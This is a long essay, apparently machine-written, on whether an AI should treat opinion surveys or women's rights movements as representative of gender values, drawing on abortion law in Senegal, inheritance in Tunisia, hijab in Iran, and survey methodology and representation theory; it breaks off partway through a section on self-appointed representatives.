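# Women's Rights Movements or Survey Majorities: Whose Voice Should an AI Treat as Representative of a Society's Gender Values?

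## The conflict between activists and majorities, and the questions an AI may be asked about it

A society's gender values are its members' views about what women and men may do, own and owe to each other. One source of evidence about them is opinion surveys, which record the answers of a representative sample of adults. Another is women's rights movements, the organisations and campaigns within the society that seek to change women's legal or social position. These movements sometimes make demands that most of the adults surveyed, including women, reject. An AI system that answers questions about the society has to give some weight to both sources, and how much each gets depends on what the user wants to know.

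In Senegal, for example, abortion is a crime under the penal code. The code of medical ethics permits it only if three doctors, one of them appointed by a court, confirm that it is necessary to save the woman's life, and according to Ibis Reproductive Health's *A qualitative study on abortion experiences and perspectives in Senegal* there is no exception for rape or incest. Farm Radio's *Senegal* (2021) reports on the campaign by Senegalese women's associations for such an exception, and on Maimouna, who became pregnant at 16 when her father raped her in a village in the Kaolack region. Two of the organisations involved, the Association of Senegalese Women Jurists and the network WiLDAF Senegal, joined the international human rights federation FIDH in a 2014 inquiry that FIDH's *Double peine* describes. The African Union's Maputo Protocol of 2003, which Senegal has ratified, supports their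 demand because it requires states to authorise medical abortion after rape and incest. They also have a public health argument, since FIDH's *Protocole de Maputo et légalisation de l’avortement médicalisé en cas de viol* (2025) ranks unsafe abortion as the fifth leading cause of maternal death in Senegal and attributes half of emergency maternity admissions to it. According to SenePlus' *Le cri silencieux des femmes violées*, the ministry for women and the family declined to act on the protocol in December 2023 because it was "not the moment".

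Public opinion seems to be with the ministry. *Views on sexual and reproductive health and rights present a mixed picture* (Amewunou and Asunka, 2026) reports on surveys in seven West African countries, including Senegal. On average, 57% of respondents said that ending a pregnancy that results from rape or incest is never justified, and 41% said that it sometimes or always is. The average weights each country equally, so the Senegalese figures could be higher or lower. However, Senegal's answers to related questions do not suggest an unusually permissive country. *Africans strongly support women’s autonomy in marriage and reproductive decisions* (Twum, Govender and Asunka, 2025) found that 68% of Senegalese disagree that women should decide for themselves when to have children and how many, and that 90% think economic hardship never justifies an abortion.

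Most of the same Senegalese respondents supported other rights for women, with 69% agreeing that girls and women should decide whether and when to marry and 79% that a pregnant girl should be able to stay at school. Afrobarometer's *Africans support women's autonomy and equal opportunity* (2026) reports 57% support for equal rights to jobs across 38 African countries. Majorities and movements conflict over particular demands, such as abortion in Senegal or equal inheritance in Morocco, one of the Arab countries covered by DW's *Why women's inheritance reform has stalled across Arab world* (2026).

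### Surveys, movements and the women on both sides

All these African figures come from Afrobarometer, a survey network that interviews people face to face in the language they choose. It is one of several projects that run national value surveys, which put a standard questionnaire to a representative sample of adults every few years. The World Values Survey is the widest, with seven waves since 1981 in more than 90 countries. The Arab Barometer runs similar surveys in the Middle East and North Africa, and Wilson Center's *Arab Barometer 2024 Gender Report Launch* describes it as the largest public collection of data on the views of the region's citizens.

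Afrobarometer's national samples run from 1,200 to 2,400 adults, which gives a margin of error of three to two percentage points at 95% confidence. If the network drew many samples of that size in the same way, about 95 in 100 would land within the margin of the true share. Sampling error is therefore not a serious concern for a national result of 68%. Doubling the number of interviews would cut the margin by less than a third, because it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The margin doesn't measure whether people understood the question or answered it candidly.

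A survey majority is the answer that more than half of a survey's sample gives to a particular question at a particular time, and it can grow or shrink. In *Gender Attitudes and Trends in MENA*, Roche (2024) finds that support for women's equal rights in the Middle East and North Africa is still widespread but has slipped in recent years. Support for equal roles in public and private life was lower to begin with and has fallen further.

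Women's rights movements are harder to count than survey answers. A movement may be secular or religious, and it is seldom a single body. In Senegal, the state set up a task force of women's organisations on abortion after rape. When opponents of reform attacked "the feminists" for it, *L'avortement médicalisé en cas de viol ou d'inceste doit être autorisé*, published in SenePlus, replied that feminists had little to do with the associations on the task force. An outsider who writes "Senegalese feminists demand" blurs a distinction that matters to people there. Opponents who organise against a women's rights movement form a counter-movement, and women often belong to it or lead it.

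Women are divided on positions that women's movements take, and on some questions they answer much as men do. Across the African countries where Afrobarometer asked, 50% of women and 47% of men thought abortion after rape or incest could be justified. The gap is wider on childbearing. In the seven West African countries, 49% of women and 35% of men said that women should decide when to have children and how many, which leaves the movement's position just short of a majority even among women. Age and schooling matter about as much as sex. Agreement runs from 30% among people over 55 to 46% among those under 36, and from 33% among people who never went to school to 46% or more among those with a secondary education. Women may also have different things to gain or lose from the same reform, depending on their age, schooling and where they live.

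Women are divided by their convictions as well as their circumstances. Roche distinguishes equal rights from equal roles. A woman may want the same protection from the courts as her brother and still believe that husbands should provide and wives should run the home. Many states defend their marriage laws in this way, arguing that spouses have complementary duties and rights under religious law. A woman who accepts this argument has no reason to think that a campaign for identical rights represents her, and she may join its opponents.

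### How the conflict reaches AI

People ask AI systems about their own and other countries, so this disagreement would come up anyway. Cultural alignment means making an AI system's answers match a society's values, and researchers usually measure it with surveys, which makes the disagreement more pressing. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) quotes one team that defines the measurement as simulating a sociological survey and comparing the model's responses with those of the real participants. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) have models answer World Values Survey questions as, for example, an elderly Chinese woman with little schooling. They call the distance from real respondents' answers "misalignment" and train the models further to reduce it.

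Developers have a decent motive for matching models to surveys. Czolgowski and Iyasele review earlier work in which several GPT models gave answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, whatever country the prompt named. A model that attributes Swedish opinions to a Senegalese farmer misrepresents the farmer, and people outside the West have good reason to resent that. Matching the survey corrects this mistake, but it also makes the survey the standard for a correct answer. A model asked to answer as a typical Senegalese respondent will rightly score badly if it gives the views of the women's associations instead, because it has misreported a typical opinion. But if the developer applies the same score to every prompt about Senegal and women, the model learns to give the majority's view even when the user wanted to know something else.

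Branco and colleagues reject the survey method for a different reason. They argue that what a group regards as its own culture often has little to do with the class and education categories researchers use to sort survey answers. The Portuguese, for example, love fado whatever their schooling. In their view, a table of opinions describes a culture poorly even when every figure in it is correct.

### Okin's question and the problem of adaptive preferences

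Political philosophers argued over who speaks for a culture well before this. In 1997 Susan Moller Okin, a political theorist at Stanford, published the essay "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?", and her *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998) develops the argument. Okin criticized group rights, the special rights that some liberals wanted to give minority cultures within a state. Will Kymlicka, the best-known defender of such rights, held that people need a secure culture of their own to choose how to live and to respect themselves. Okin asked which people within a culture benefit in this way. She argued that a culture assigns different places to its sons and daughters, and that a girl's self-respect depends at least as much on her place within the culture as on its survival. She added that religious and cultural groups usually most want to control the law of marriage, divorce and inheritance,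 so protecting "cultural practices" burdens women more than men. Yet the people who explain to outsiders what the culture requires are often men with power in it.

Okin's 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* describes a case from India in which a successful lawyer divorced his 73-year-old wife against her will, after forty years of marriage and five children. Under Muslim divorce law as India applied it, he owed her support only for a short time. The Supreme Court ordered him to pay under a general law against leaving people destitute. This caused an outcry in the Muslim community, which saw a court of the Hindu majority meddling in its affairs, and in 1986 the government passed a law that undid the judgment. The complaint about outside interference had some merit. But the government treated the community as having one view, and divorced wives had little say in what that view was.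 Women in such a group have less power than men even where they make up half of it.

Okin argued that no group should be granted special rights until its women have had their say. She especially wanted young women to be heard, since older women often end up enforcing the rules that once bound them. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, replied that preferring the younger, "non-co-opted" women smacks a little of "divide and rule". He had a point, because outsiders, including AI developers, can get whatever answer they like if they decide which women are independent enough to count.

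A good national survey partly meets Okin's demand, because it asks women individually instead of leaving the answer to the elders. It does not address her deeper worry, which Parekh summarises in *Varied Moral World* as the claim that sexist cultures condition women to think poorly of themselves and to accept their subordination. If so, a woman's answer may be shaped by the very arrangement she is judging.

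Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person forms it by adjusting to restricted options, as Aesop's fox does when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A woman who never had any say over how many children she has may stop wanting a say, and may tell an interviewer that husbands should decide such things. Her neighbour may give the same answer because of a faith that she has examined and would keep under any law. A questionnaire records the two answers identically. They differ in whether the view would survive if other options were open and familiar, and a single round of interviews can rarely establish that.

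The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. Someone who labels every unwelcome answer adaptive can dismiss any disagreement, and ends up overruling the women whose freedom they meant to defend. Activists' preferences are also shaped by their surroundings, such as universities or organisations that depend on donors. It seems fairer to ask for evidence that a particular answer is adaptive, such as women changing their minds once they gain an income or a way out of marriage, and otherwise to take women at their word about what they think.

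### Four questions that sound alike

Suppose a user asks, "What are Senegal's values on abortion after rape?" The user may want to know what people there believe (the descriptive question), who may speak for them (the representation question), what is right (the moral question), or what one person should do (the advice question). A survey majority settles much of the descriptive question but progressively less of the other three, so the AI should first work out which question the user is asking.

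"What do most Senegalese think about abortion after rape?" is a descriptive question about the majority, and a movement's disagreement doesn't change the answer. An honest reply should mention the campaign as a fact about a minority, or as news, give the shares on each side, and say that the 57% is a seven-country average. An AI can't use the survey to answer other descriptive questions, such as what Senegalese law provides or what the Maputo Protocol requires.

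One example of a representation question is whether the associations that campaign for legal abortion after rape speak for Senegalese women. Anyone who answers yes makes a representative claim, which is a claim that someone speaks for others, whether or not those others chose the speaker. If the user is asking whether the associations express what most women now think, a survey can settle it, provided that it reports Senegalese women's answers to this very question rather than an average over both sexes and seven countries. But the associations may instead claim to speak for girls in Maimouna's position, who are few in any sample, or for women's legal interests, much as a lawyer speaks for a client without polling the client's relatives. A majority against the reform does not refute either claim. It also does not authorize anyone else, such as a preacher who agrees with the 57%, to speak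 for that majority.

The moral question is the one on which majorities and movements conflict: "Is it unjust that a girl in Senegal has no right to an abortion after rape?" The political philosopher Michael Walzer draws a distinction that applies here in *A Critique of Philosophical Conversation*. Debate in an assembly ends with a vote, and the state then enforces the winning policy. Walzer observes that the losers are unlikely to agree that the policy is right merely because more people voted for it. They concede only that it is the right one to enforce for the time being. He compares this to a jury's verdict, which the state treats as true although everyone knows that juries make mistakes.

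So a vote can settle what the law will be without settling whether it is just. An opinion survey settles less, because its respondents have not debated the question and no government is bound by their answers. Those who would defer to proper procedure also have to account for Senegal's ratification of the Maputo Protocol, which followed procedure too. Walzer, whose reliance on a society's shared understandings Okin criticised elsewhere, is not hostile to majorities, and there are fair reasons to give them weight even on a moral question. The people who answered live under the law and may see costs that a distant observer misses. A view that most of a population holds also deserves its best statement before anyone rejects it, and in this case that view is that the unborn child has done no wrong. But it still has to be judged as an argument, and the number of people who share it adds little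 to its force. Walzer remarks that people often agree out of weakness, fear or ignorance, but also that they often disagree out of pride or spite, which is a reason not to treat dissent as proof of insight.

Finally, a user may ask for advice: "My sister is 17 and pregnant after a rape. We live in Kaolack. What can she do?" Almost nothing in the survey helps her. She needs to know the medical options and their dangers, what the law allows, and the penalty for an illegal abortion, which SenePlus gives as two years in prison even after rape. What she wants comes first. Public opinion is relevant because it may affect whom she can safely tell. The women's associations may also be useful to her, perhaps for legal help, whether or not they speak for most Senegalese women.

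### Evidence for the wrong question

A system can have every figure right and still fail the user by answering one of these questions with evidence for another. If a user asks whether the law is unjust, the system may reply that most respondents in the region think abortion after rape is never justified. This is true, but it doesn't show whether those respondents are right. The opposite mistake is equally tempting. If a user asks what Senegalese women think, the system may report what the associations demand, as if that were a survey of women's opinions. A subtler version of this mistake is to infer that the campaigners speak for Senegalese women because their cause is just, when whether a movement is right is a separate question from how many people support it.

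In the rules for their test of cultural alignment, Branco and colleagues guard against the first slip by requiring annotators to write factual questions with a single correct answer. They give "Who is right in the debate over the legalization of abortion?" as an example of a question to leave out. This is sound practice for a test, which needs an answer key, but a chatbot cannot exclude such questions because users will ask them anyway, often together with a descriptive one. For example, "Most people in Senegal are against abortion even after rape, so aren't these activists just wrong?" contains a factual premise and a moral conclusion. The system should correct the premise, since the published majority is for seven countries combined, not Senegal alone, and then tell the user that the conclusion would not follow even if the Senegalese figure were 90%.

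## Reading a survey majority on gender

Surveys are valuable because they count people whom other sources miss. Only 4% of Tunisians belong to a civic organisation, according to Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report* (2026), so the country's associations represent a small and unusual part of the population. Street protests are also a poor guide to what Tunisians think. Ben Yahmed and Yerkes noted in *God or Man in Tunisia?* (2018) that the crowds who demonstrated for and against equal inheritance in 2018 were mostly middle-aged and seldom gathered outside the capital.

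Pollsters design their samples to represent the whole adult population. The International Republican Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad, based its *Public Opinion Survey of Tunisians* (2018) on 1,202 face-to-face interviews. The pollsters divided these among all 24 governorates by population, and then between urban and rural areas. Interviewers called at every third household and followed a fixed rule for picking which adult to question, so a husband who opened the door could not answer for the family. A woman who sells bread in Kasserine, in the west of the country, had about the same chance of an interview as a lawyer in Tunis.

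A published majority also makes it harder for people with strong views to claim that a society shares them. An activist, or an AI developer who has met Tunisians only at conferences, cannot easily claim that Tunisian women want equal inheritance when most women in a poll oppose it. A preacher would also struggle to claim that women want their husbands to rule, because only 47% of Tunisian women told Arab Barometer that a man should have the final say in the family.

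All this holds only if the figure measures what the user wants to know. An AI system, or the person judging its answer, should check the question's wording, the interview conditions, the group the percentage describes and the survey date.

### What was asked?

Under Iran's penal code, women who appear in public without hijab face a fine or up to two months in prison. A pollster can ask Iranians whether women ought to cover their hair or whether the state ought to require it, and the answers may differ. In 2020 the pro-government Fars News Agency put both issues in one headline, as Frantzman reported in *Iran media reveals 70% may oppose compulsory hijab laws*. Someone had claimed on television that 70% of Iranians opposed the law. The head of the state's social affairs organisation called this incorrect and said that at least 85% of women believed in hijab. Frantzman points out that the two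 figures are compatible, since a person can keep kosher without wanting a law that makes everyone do so.

The official also said that in another survey, 55% thought a woman who does not believe in hijab should still observe it socially. That figure comes closer to supporting the law, though a person can think a woman should cover her hair and still not want the police to force her to.

Even the word "hijab" is ambiguous. In a 2018 report, summarised by the Center for Human Rights in Iran, an independent monitoring group, the research centre of Iran's parliament distinguished the strict covering that religious law requires from a looser style that shows some hair. In 2017 about 35% of people valued the strict version, while about 55% of women valued the looser one. A woman in the second group might well say she believes in hijab and still dress in a way the police would stop her for.

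If both headline figures were right, and women opposed the law as often as men did, then at least 55% of Iranian women believed in hijab but opposed compulsion, because 85% and 70% add up to 155% and must overlap by at least that much. The Group for Analyzing and Measuring Attitudes in Iran (GAMAAN), a research foundation registered in the Netherlands, got very different results from an anonymous online survey the same year. Its researchers wrote in The Conversation that 72% opposed mandatory hijab, close to the figure the official disputed, but that only 23% affirmed a religious belief in wearing it. About half of these believers wanted the state to enforce it, and only about a quarter rejected enforcement, so believers who opposed compulsion were about 6% of adults. Believing in hijab and supporting compulsion are separate questions, but the surveys give very different estimates of how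 many Iranians answer them differently.

In Tunisia the gap is between a general principle and a particular law. Sons inherit twice as much as daughters under rules from Islamic law. President Beji Caid Essebsi called for equal shares in August 2017, and a commission he had set up recommended them the following June. Human Rights Watch's *President Saied Derides the Economic and Social Rights of Tunisian Women* (2022) recounts what happened to the bill, which would have made equal shares the norm while letting anyone keep the old ones by writing a will. The Islamist party Ennahda rejected it in parliament, Essebsi died in 2019, and the bill faded away under his successor, Kais Saied, who holds that the Qur'an leaves no room for interpretation on the matter.

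Most Tunisians seem to support equal rights in general. In 2023, the vast majority said women should have the same rights as men, according to Arab Barometer's *Tunisia Report* (2024), and in 2025, 84% supported equal work opportunities. But in the International Republican Institute's poll of late 2017, 67% opposed equal inheritance, nearly all of them strongly. Men opposed it by 78% to 21% and women by 57% to 40%. Arab News' *Tunisia divided over equal inheritance for women* (2019) gave a similar figure for women while the bill was before parliament, though it may come from the same poll. KPBS (2017) quoted a deputy leader of Ennahda who had received a flood of calls from female constituents opposed to any change. Calls to a conservative party would be weak evidence by themselves, but the poll also found that most women were opposed.

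The argument from complementary duties helps to explain this. Islamic law obliges a husband to house, feed and clothe his wife, so defenders of the law regard a daughter's smaller share of an inheritance as fair. *Women in the Middle East and North Africa* (Robbins and Thomas, 2018) reports a similar mixture of equal rights and unequal roles in Tunisia. In 2016, 88% of Tunisians accepted that a married woman could work outside the home, and 58% gave the husband the final say within the home.

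The wording of the 2017 question matters too. It named Essebsi as the author of the proposal when 57% of respondents rated the government's performance as bad, so some of them may have been judging him rather than the proposal. It did not mention a right to opt out, which conservatives won only later. Ben Yahmed and Yerkes add that many who marched against the commission's report had no religious or cultural objection but were resisting secular reform from above, which reminded them of the dictatorship before 2011.

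People can also oppose the law without opposing its result. The European University Institute's *Tackling gender discrimination* describes a 2023 telephone survey of 1,505 Tunisians. Only about one in three supported an equal inheritance law, but two in three said they would even out the shares by making a gift to a daughter during their lifetime, which Tunisian law already allows. So at least about a third of adults would favour a more equal split in their own family but do not support the law. An AI can therefore say that most Tunisians, including most women, opposed Essebsi's plan, but it would be wrong to say that most want their daughters to have less.

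### Could people answer freely?

An Iranian who opposes the hijab law may hide her view from an interviewer, because the government imprisons people for protesting against it. Iran's official surveys have this problem, and they are also published late and only in part. The parliamentary report drew on surveys by the Iranian Students Polling Agency (ISPA), which found that 35% of respondents in 2006 and 49% in 2014 considered hijab a personal matter and opposed state enforcement. Over the same period, the share who wanted the state to confront badly covered women fell from 55% to about 40%. The report often omits who the respondents were, when they were interviewed and how the pollsters chose them.

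The Iranian president's office released almost the same figures in February 2018, when they were already more than three years old. Police had just arrested dozens of women for protesting against compulsory hijab. DW's *Half of Iran wants to drop headscarf laws* (2018) treats the release as a political gambit by President Hassan Rouhani. A government that chooses when to publish a poll can also withhold it, so the published official figures may be an unrepresentative selection.

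GAMAAN gives up random sampling to keep respondents anonymous. *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (Maleki 2025) describes a survey it ran in June 2024 with help from Psiphon, a tool for getting round internet censorship. The survey drew responses from 77,216 people inside Iran. People who use such tools are unlikely to be typical, so GAMAAN weights their answers. If graduates made up 60% of respondents but only 30% of adults, for example, each graduate's answer would count for half. Weighting reduces precision because a few people with heavy weights stand for many others. GAMAAN puts its effective sample at 20,492, meaning that the weighted answers are about as precise as that many answers from a simple random sample. The results describe only literate adults.

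The usual formula, which would give a sample of that size a margin of error below one percentage point, doesn't apply here because it assumes that the pollster chose people at random. GAMAAN didn't, and weighting can't make up for that. A village grandmother who uses Psiphon has to represent many who don't, and she may disagree with them on many questions.

GAMAAN's researchers reply that their weighted data reproduce known employment rates, household incomes and home languages. Their results also match those of conventional surveys on neutral questions but differ sharply on sensitive ones such as religion. The researchers take this as a sign that people conceal their views from conventional interviewers. That may be so, but the same pattern would appear if GAMAAN's respondents were typical in employment, income and language but had unusual politics. The researchers try to correct for this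 by also weighting on one political variable, and they acknowledge that supporters of the regime are hard to reach. They also report that the regime sent bots to at least one survey.

The presidential election of June 2024 offered a rare test of the survey methods. ISPA, which interviewed people face to face, and Stasis, which telephoned them, both forecast a turnout of 51%. GAMAAN forecast between 22% and 35%, depending on whether undecided people voted. The official figure was 40%. GAMAAN came closer, but the top of its range was still 5 points too low, while the other forecasts were 11 points too high. Each method missed in the direction its critics would have predicted, although people in many countries overstate their intention to vote, which could also explain the high forecasts. Maleki considers official turnout figures unreliable because the authorities have inflated them before,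 and if they did so again in 2024, GAMAAN was even closer.

These errors probably run in opposite directions, so comparing the two kinds of survey is useful when they cover the same question. Fear should push answers in official interviews towards the government's line, while GAMAAN's sample probably leans towards the government's opponents. In official interviews, opposition to enforcing hijab rose by 14 points in the eight years to 2014. At that pace it would have reached about 60% by 2020, when GAMAAN measured 72%. An AI can reasonably say that most Iranians probably opposed compulsory hijab by then, but that the size of the majority is unknown.

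Respondents also adjust their answers to the interviewer. Blaydes and Gillum (2013), in *Religiosity-of-Interviewer Effects*, studied about 1,200 women in Greater Cairo, some of whom spoke to an interviewer in a headscarf and some to one without. When the interviewer wore a headscarf, Muslim women described themselves as more religious and more observant of Islamic norms, while Coptic Christian women played down their Christianity. The effects were largest among younger, poorer and less educated women, whom surveys are supposed to reach when activists do not.

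*Does Interviewer Religious Dress Affect Survey Responses?* (Benstead 2014) analysed 2007 interviews with a national sample of 800 Moroccans and found that the interviewer's dress affected answers to four of six religiously sensitive questions. Another 2014 article by Benstead on Morocco found that men expressed more egalitarian views to female interviewers than to male ones. *Do I Look and Sound Religious?* examined a 2013 survey in Tunisia and found that people gave more religious answers to veiled interviewers than to unveiled ones, and that the interviewers' own religious attitudes had an independent effect.

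*Gender Based Research and Interviewer Effects* reports that respondents in 26 Latin American and Caribbean countries were 4.5 percentage points more likely to rate men as superior political leaders if a man interviewed them. The effect isn't universal. *Does matching interviewer and respondent gender improve data quality* reports on a telephone survey in India in which men gave male and female interviewers much the same answers, perhaps because men have little reason to hide conservative views where most people share them.

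An effect of 4.5 points can matter when a result is close. In 2025, 54% of Tunisians thought that men are generally better political leaders, and if men had conducted all the interviews, an effect of that size could account for the entire majority. It could not account for the 67% majority against equal inheritance. The experiments also don't show which answer is sincere. A woman in Cairo may be exaggerating her piety to a veiled interviewer or hiding it from an unveiled one.

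Some evidence also suggests that Tunisians who oppose the inheritance law are not merely conforming. In the 2023 telephone survey, 60% of respondents underestimated how many others supported reform, and they were less likely to support it themselves. If they had merely been following an imagined consensus, correcting the mistake should have changed some minds. The researcher told a random third of the sample the true level of support, together with information about gifts, and found no significant change in attitudes among those who had underestimated it.

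### Whose majority is it?

A national majority can consist mainly of the people a rule favours. Arab Barometer's *Gender Data in Light of Covid 19 Crisis* reports how many men and women in 12 countries agreed that husbands should have the final say in all family decisions. In Kuwait, 83% of men and 43% of women agreed. With equal numbers of men and women, that would be a 63% majority overall, even though most women did not agree. In Algeria, 78% of men and 63% of women agreed, so the rule had majority support among both sexes. More than half of women agreed in six of the 12 countries.

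Tunisia is a harder case. In 2025, 57% of Tunisians said that a man should have the final say, made up of 71% of men and 47% of women. Whether most women there agree depends on the margin of error. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half. Arab Barometer interviewed 1,023 people, so the margin for the whole sample is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,023), or 3.1 percentage points. If half of them were women, about 512, the margin for women is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 512), or 4.3 points. The true share of women who would give men the final say is therefore probably between 43% and 51%, and an AI should say that women are about evenly divided. It can be much more confident that women differ from men, because the gap is 24 points and the margin for the difference between the two groups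 is only about 6.

The real margins are wider because Arab Barometer interviews people in clusters to save travel. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten in different places. The published margin of 3 points matches the simple formula, so it probably doesn't account for clustering. If clustering doubled the variance, every margin would grow by a factor of 1.41, to 4.3 points for the whole sample and 6.1 for women. The national majority of 57% would still be above half after subtracting the margin. So would the 57% of women who opposed equal inheritance in 2017, but only just, since that sample contained about 600 women.

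Results for smaller groups need still more caution. Arab Reform Initiative's *Youth perceptions of gender equality in Tunisia* cites research in which about 30% of older Tunisians, but almost 50% of younger ones, rejected the idea that men make better political leaders. In 2025, however, young Tunisians were less likely than their elders to want reserved seats for women in parliament (70% compared with 78%). If a fifth of the 2025 sample was under 30, that group had about 205 people and a margin of error of nearly 7 points before any allowance for clustering. Neither result is strong evidence that one generation is more egalitarian than the other. The difference by schooling is more solid, with 40% of college-educated Tunisians and 61% of the rest giving a man the final say.

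Breaking a result down by group can also strengthen it. In GAMAAN's 2020 survey, opposition to mandatory hijab was highest among women, young people and urban graduates, but majorities of men, rural people, people over 50 and people without higher education also opposed it. Whatever the sample's faults, opposition within it was not limited to educated women in Tehran.

Sex is only a rough guide to who a rule disadvantages. It works fairly well for the hijab law, since the police stop women for showing their hair, but less well for inheritance, since a woman whose parents own nothing loses nothing when sons get double. A survey still gives her answer the same weight as that of a farmer's daughter with three brothers, which is right if the user wants to know what Tunisians think. If the user asks what the women who lose by the rule think, the AI needs a figure for women with brothers and something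 to inherit, and the average for all women is a poor substitute.

### How old is the figure?

The share of Tunisians who give a man the final say was 58% in 2016, 43% in 2021 and 57% in 2025. An AI that relied on the 2021 figure would tell users that most Tunisians had given up the idea, and a model trained to match that year's average would answer as if they had. The 2021 survey could still have been accurate when Arab Barometer published it. Arab Barometer notes that the regional decline in support for equality that Roche described also reversed an earlier improvement. So no rule for updating an old figure is safe, including the assumption that opinion has since become more liberal.

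Iranian opinion has moved further. According to the parliamentary report, 86% of respondents in 1986 took a negative view of people who rejected hijab, but by 1992 only about 41% called going without it a moral flaw. The questions differ, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Still, an AI that cites the 1986 figure as Iran's values is describing the first decade after the revolution. Even GAMAAN's 72% dates from before September 2022, when Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf and mass protests followed.

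What women wear in public has changed a great deal since then. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (June 2026) reported that the patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was common, although the law remained in force and the change was uneven. The Korea Times' *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (September 2026) described women wearing crop tops in Tehran cafes and one woman who went bareheaded to a government office on an errand. Hard-liners were demanding a clampdown, but other leaders feared a public backlash while the country was at war and its economy was close to collapse.

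When the police enforced the rule strictly, a covered head showed only that a woman wanted to avoid arrest. Now that the risk is lower, an uncovered head is better evidence of what a woman prefers. But the reports come mostly from Tehran, partly from its affluent north, so they can't be turned into a national percentage. They also give little evidence of whether women who still cover their hair want the state to compel others to do so. An AI answering in late 2026 should give the 2020 figure with its date and method, describe the change on the streets separately, and add that the law still stands.

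A law can be an even worse guide to opinion than an old survey. The Taliban have barred Afghan girls from school beyond the sixth grade since they took power in 2021. In 2025 UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, reported on a door-to-door survey of more than 2,000 Afghans, in which 92% said it was important for girls to continue their education. Some respondents may have given the answer they thought the UN wanted. But fear of the Taliban should push answers the other way, and politeness is unlikely to account for a majority that large. Here the survey majority and the women's rights movement agree, and an AI that treated Taliban policy as evidence of Afghan values would misrepresent both.

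### Can an AI discount women's answers as adaptive?

Even if a figure passes every check and most Tunisian women really did oppose equal inheritance, a critic may give their answers little weight as adaptive preferences, arguing that people judge a rule poorly when they have never known an alternative. Arab News reports that fewer than 5% of Tunisian women are registered landowners, and government figures from 2014 show that in 85% of cases women got no land when their fathers died.

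One of the women in that report, Souad Gharsalli, inherited half as much land near Kasserine as her brothers. One brother then asked his sisters, who could read only a little, to sign a document, and they later found out they had given up their claim. A local lawyer says other sisters give up their share willingly, because they love their brothers and want no trouble. A woman who never expects to get land, and who may need a brother's help if her marriage fails, has good reason to tell an interviewer that the present law is fine.

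The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that adaptive preferences exist but limits what others may infer from them. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that hinder flourishing, and she would probably change it under better conditions or after examining it. A hard upbringing alone therefore doesn't make a preference inappropriately adaptive. A devout woman who wishes to cover her hair can flourish, so her wish doesn't meet the definition, even if she had few other options as a girl.

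Opposition to equal inheritance is a better candidate, since owning nothing can trap a woman in a violent marriage. Human Rights Watch interviewed 30 Tunisian survivors of domestic violence, and all of them said financial dependence made it harder to leave. It is less clear whether women change their minds once they have more resources of their own. Educated Tunisians support male authority less, which suggests that women might, but schooling may change people's convictions as well as their options. The 2023 experiment doesn't settle the question either, because a telephone call doesn't change the respondent's circumstances.

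Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences have lost the ability to choose. Many are making the best trade-off available. A sister who lets her brother keep the olive trees may be doing so to keep his protection, and she may be right about how much that protection matters, even if she would take the land if she could have both. Accepting poor terms over land also doesn't discredit her judgement on other subjects. Khader wants outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference to talk it over with the person and help widen her options, rather than decide for her.

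An AI system can't talk to the women in a sample, so it should report their answers as they gave them and mention the evidence about land and family pressure as context. Discounting the answers of the 57% of women who opposed equal inheritance would do little for the reformers, because it would not raise support among women above 40%.

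## When a women's movement can claim to speak for women

The lack of an election doesn't by itself settle whether a movement can speak for women. Few people now think Martin Luther King had no standing to speak for Black Americans, though nobody elected him. The same reasoning applies to the Association of Senegalese Women Jurists, which opponents of legal abortion after rape can dismiss as unelected. Political theorists have developed other ways to judge unelected spokespeople. An AI system that describes a movement applies some such standard, even if its developers never chose one.

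### What the claim consists of

*The Representative Claim*, by the political theorist Michael Saward (2006), treats representation as a claim that others may refuse. Election candidates make such claims, but so do protesters, charities and rock stars. In Saward's account, a maker presents a subject (a person or group) as standing for an object, which is a description of certain people. The referent is those people as they really are, and the audience is whoever the maker hopes to convince. In Senegal, the women's associations are both the makers and the subject. Their object is a description of girls whom the law compels to bear a rapist's child. The referent is the girls and women of Senegal, many of whom would describe themselves differently. The audience includes the ministry, the press and those same women.

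Saward compares the object of a representative claim, meaning its portrayal of a group, with a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is a picture of Rembrandt and not the man himself. Nobody can learn a group's interests simply by observing the group, because every description leaves things out. An activist who portrays Senegalese women as victims of the penal code is choosing what to include, and so is a preacher who portrays them as mothers who welcome every child. An AI that repeats either description without saying whose it is adopts it as its own.

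The people a claim describes can object to it. Saward calls this "reading back" a claim and gives the example "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they need a platform to object, and a claim can silence them by taking up the space in which they might have spoken. In *What's going on in representation*, Saward advises observers to ask what the people concerned think of a claim and whether they have a chance to make counter-claims about themselves.

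Saward describes representative claims but deliberately does not judge which of them deserve acceptance. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* amends his account by distinguishing two kinds of representation, acting for people and portraying them as something. A movement may do one well and the other badly. For example, women lawyers may defend a pregnant 16-year-old well in court but give a journalist a false picture of what Senegalese women want.

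### Who stands behind an unelected spokesperson

*The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" in 2000, after protesters had shut down trade talks in Seattle. Its point was that charities, unlike governments, don't answer to voters. Laura Montanaro tries to answer the question in *Who Elected Oxfam?*, which is about self-appointed representatives, people who claim to speak for others without being elected or holding state office. King and the singer Bono are both examples. Bono claims to represent Africans on debt and AIDS, and the leaders of the G8 countries have received him in that role.

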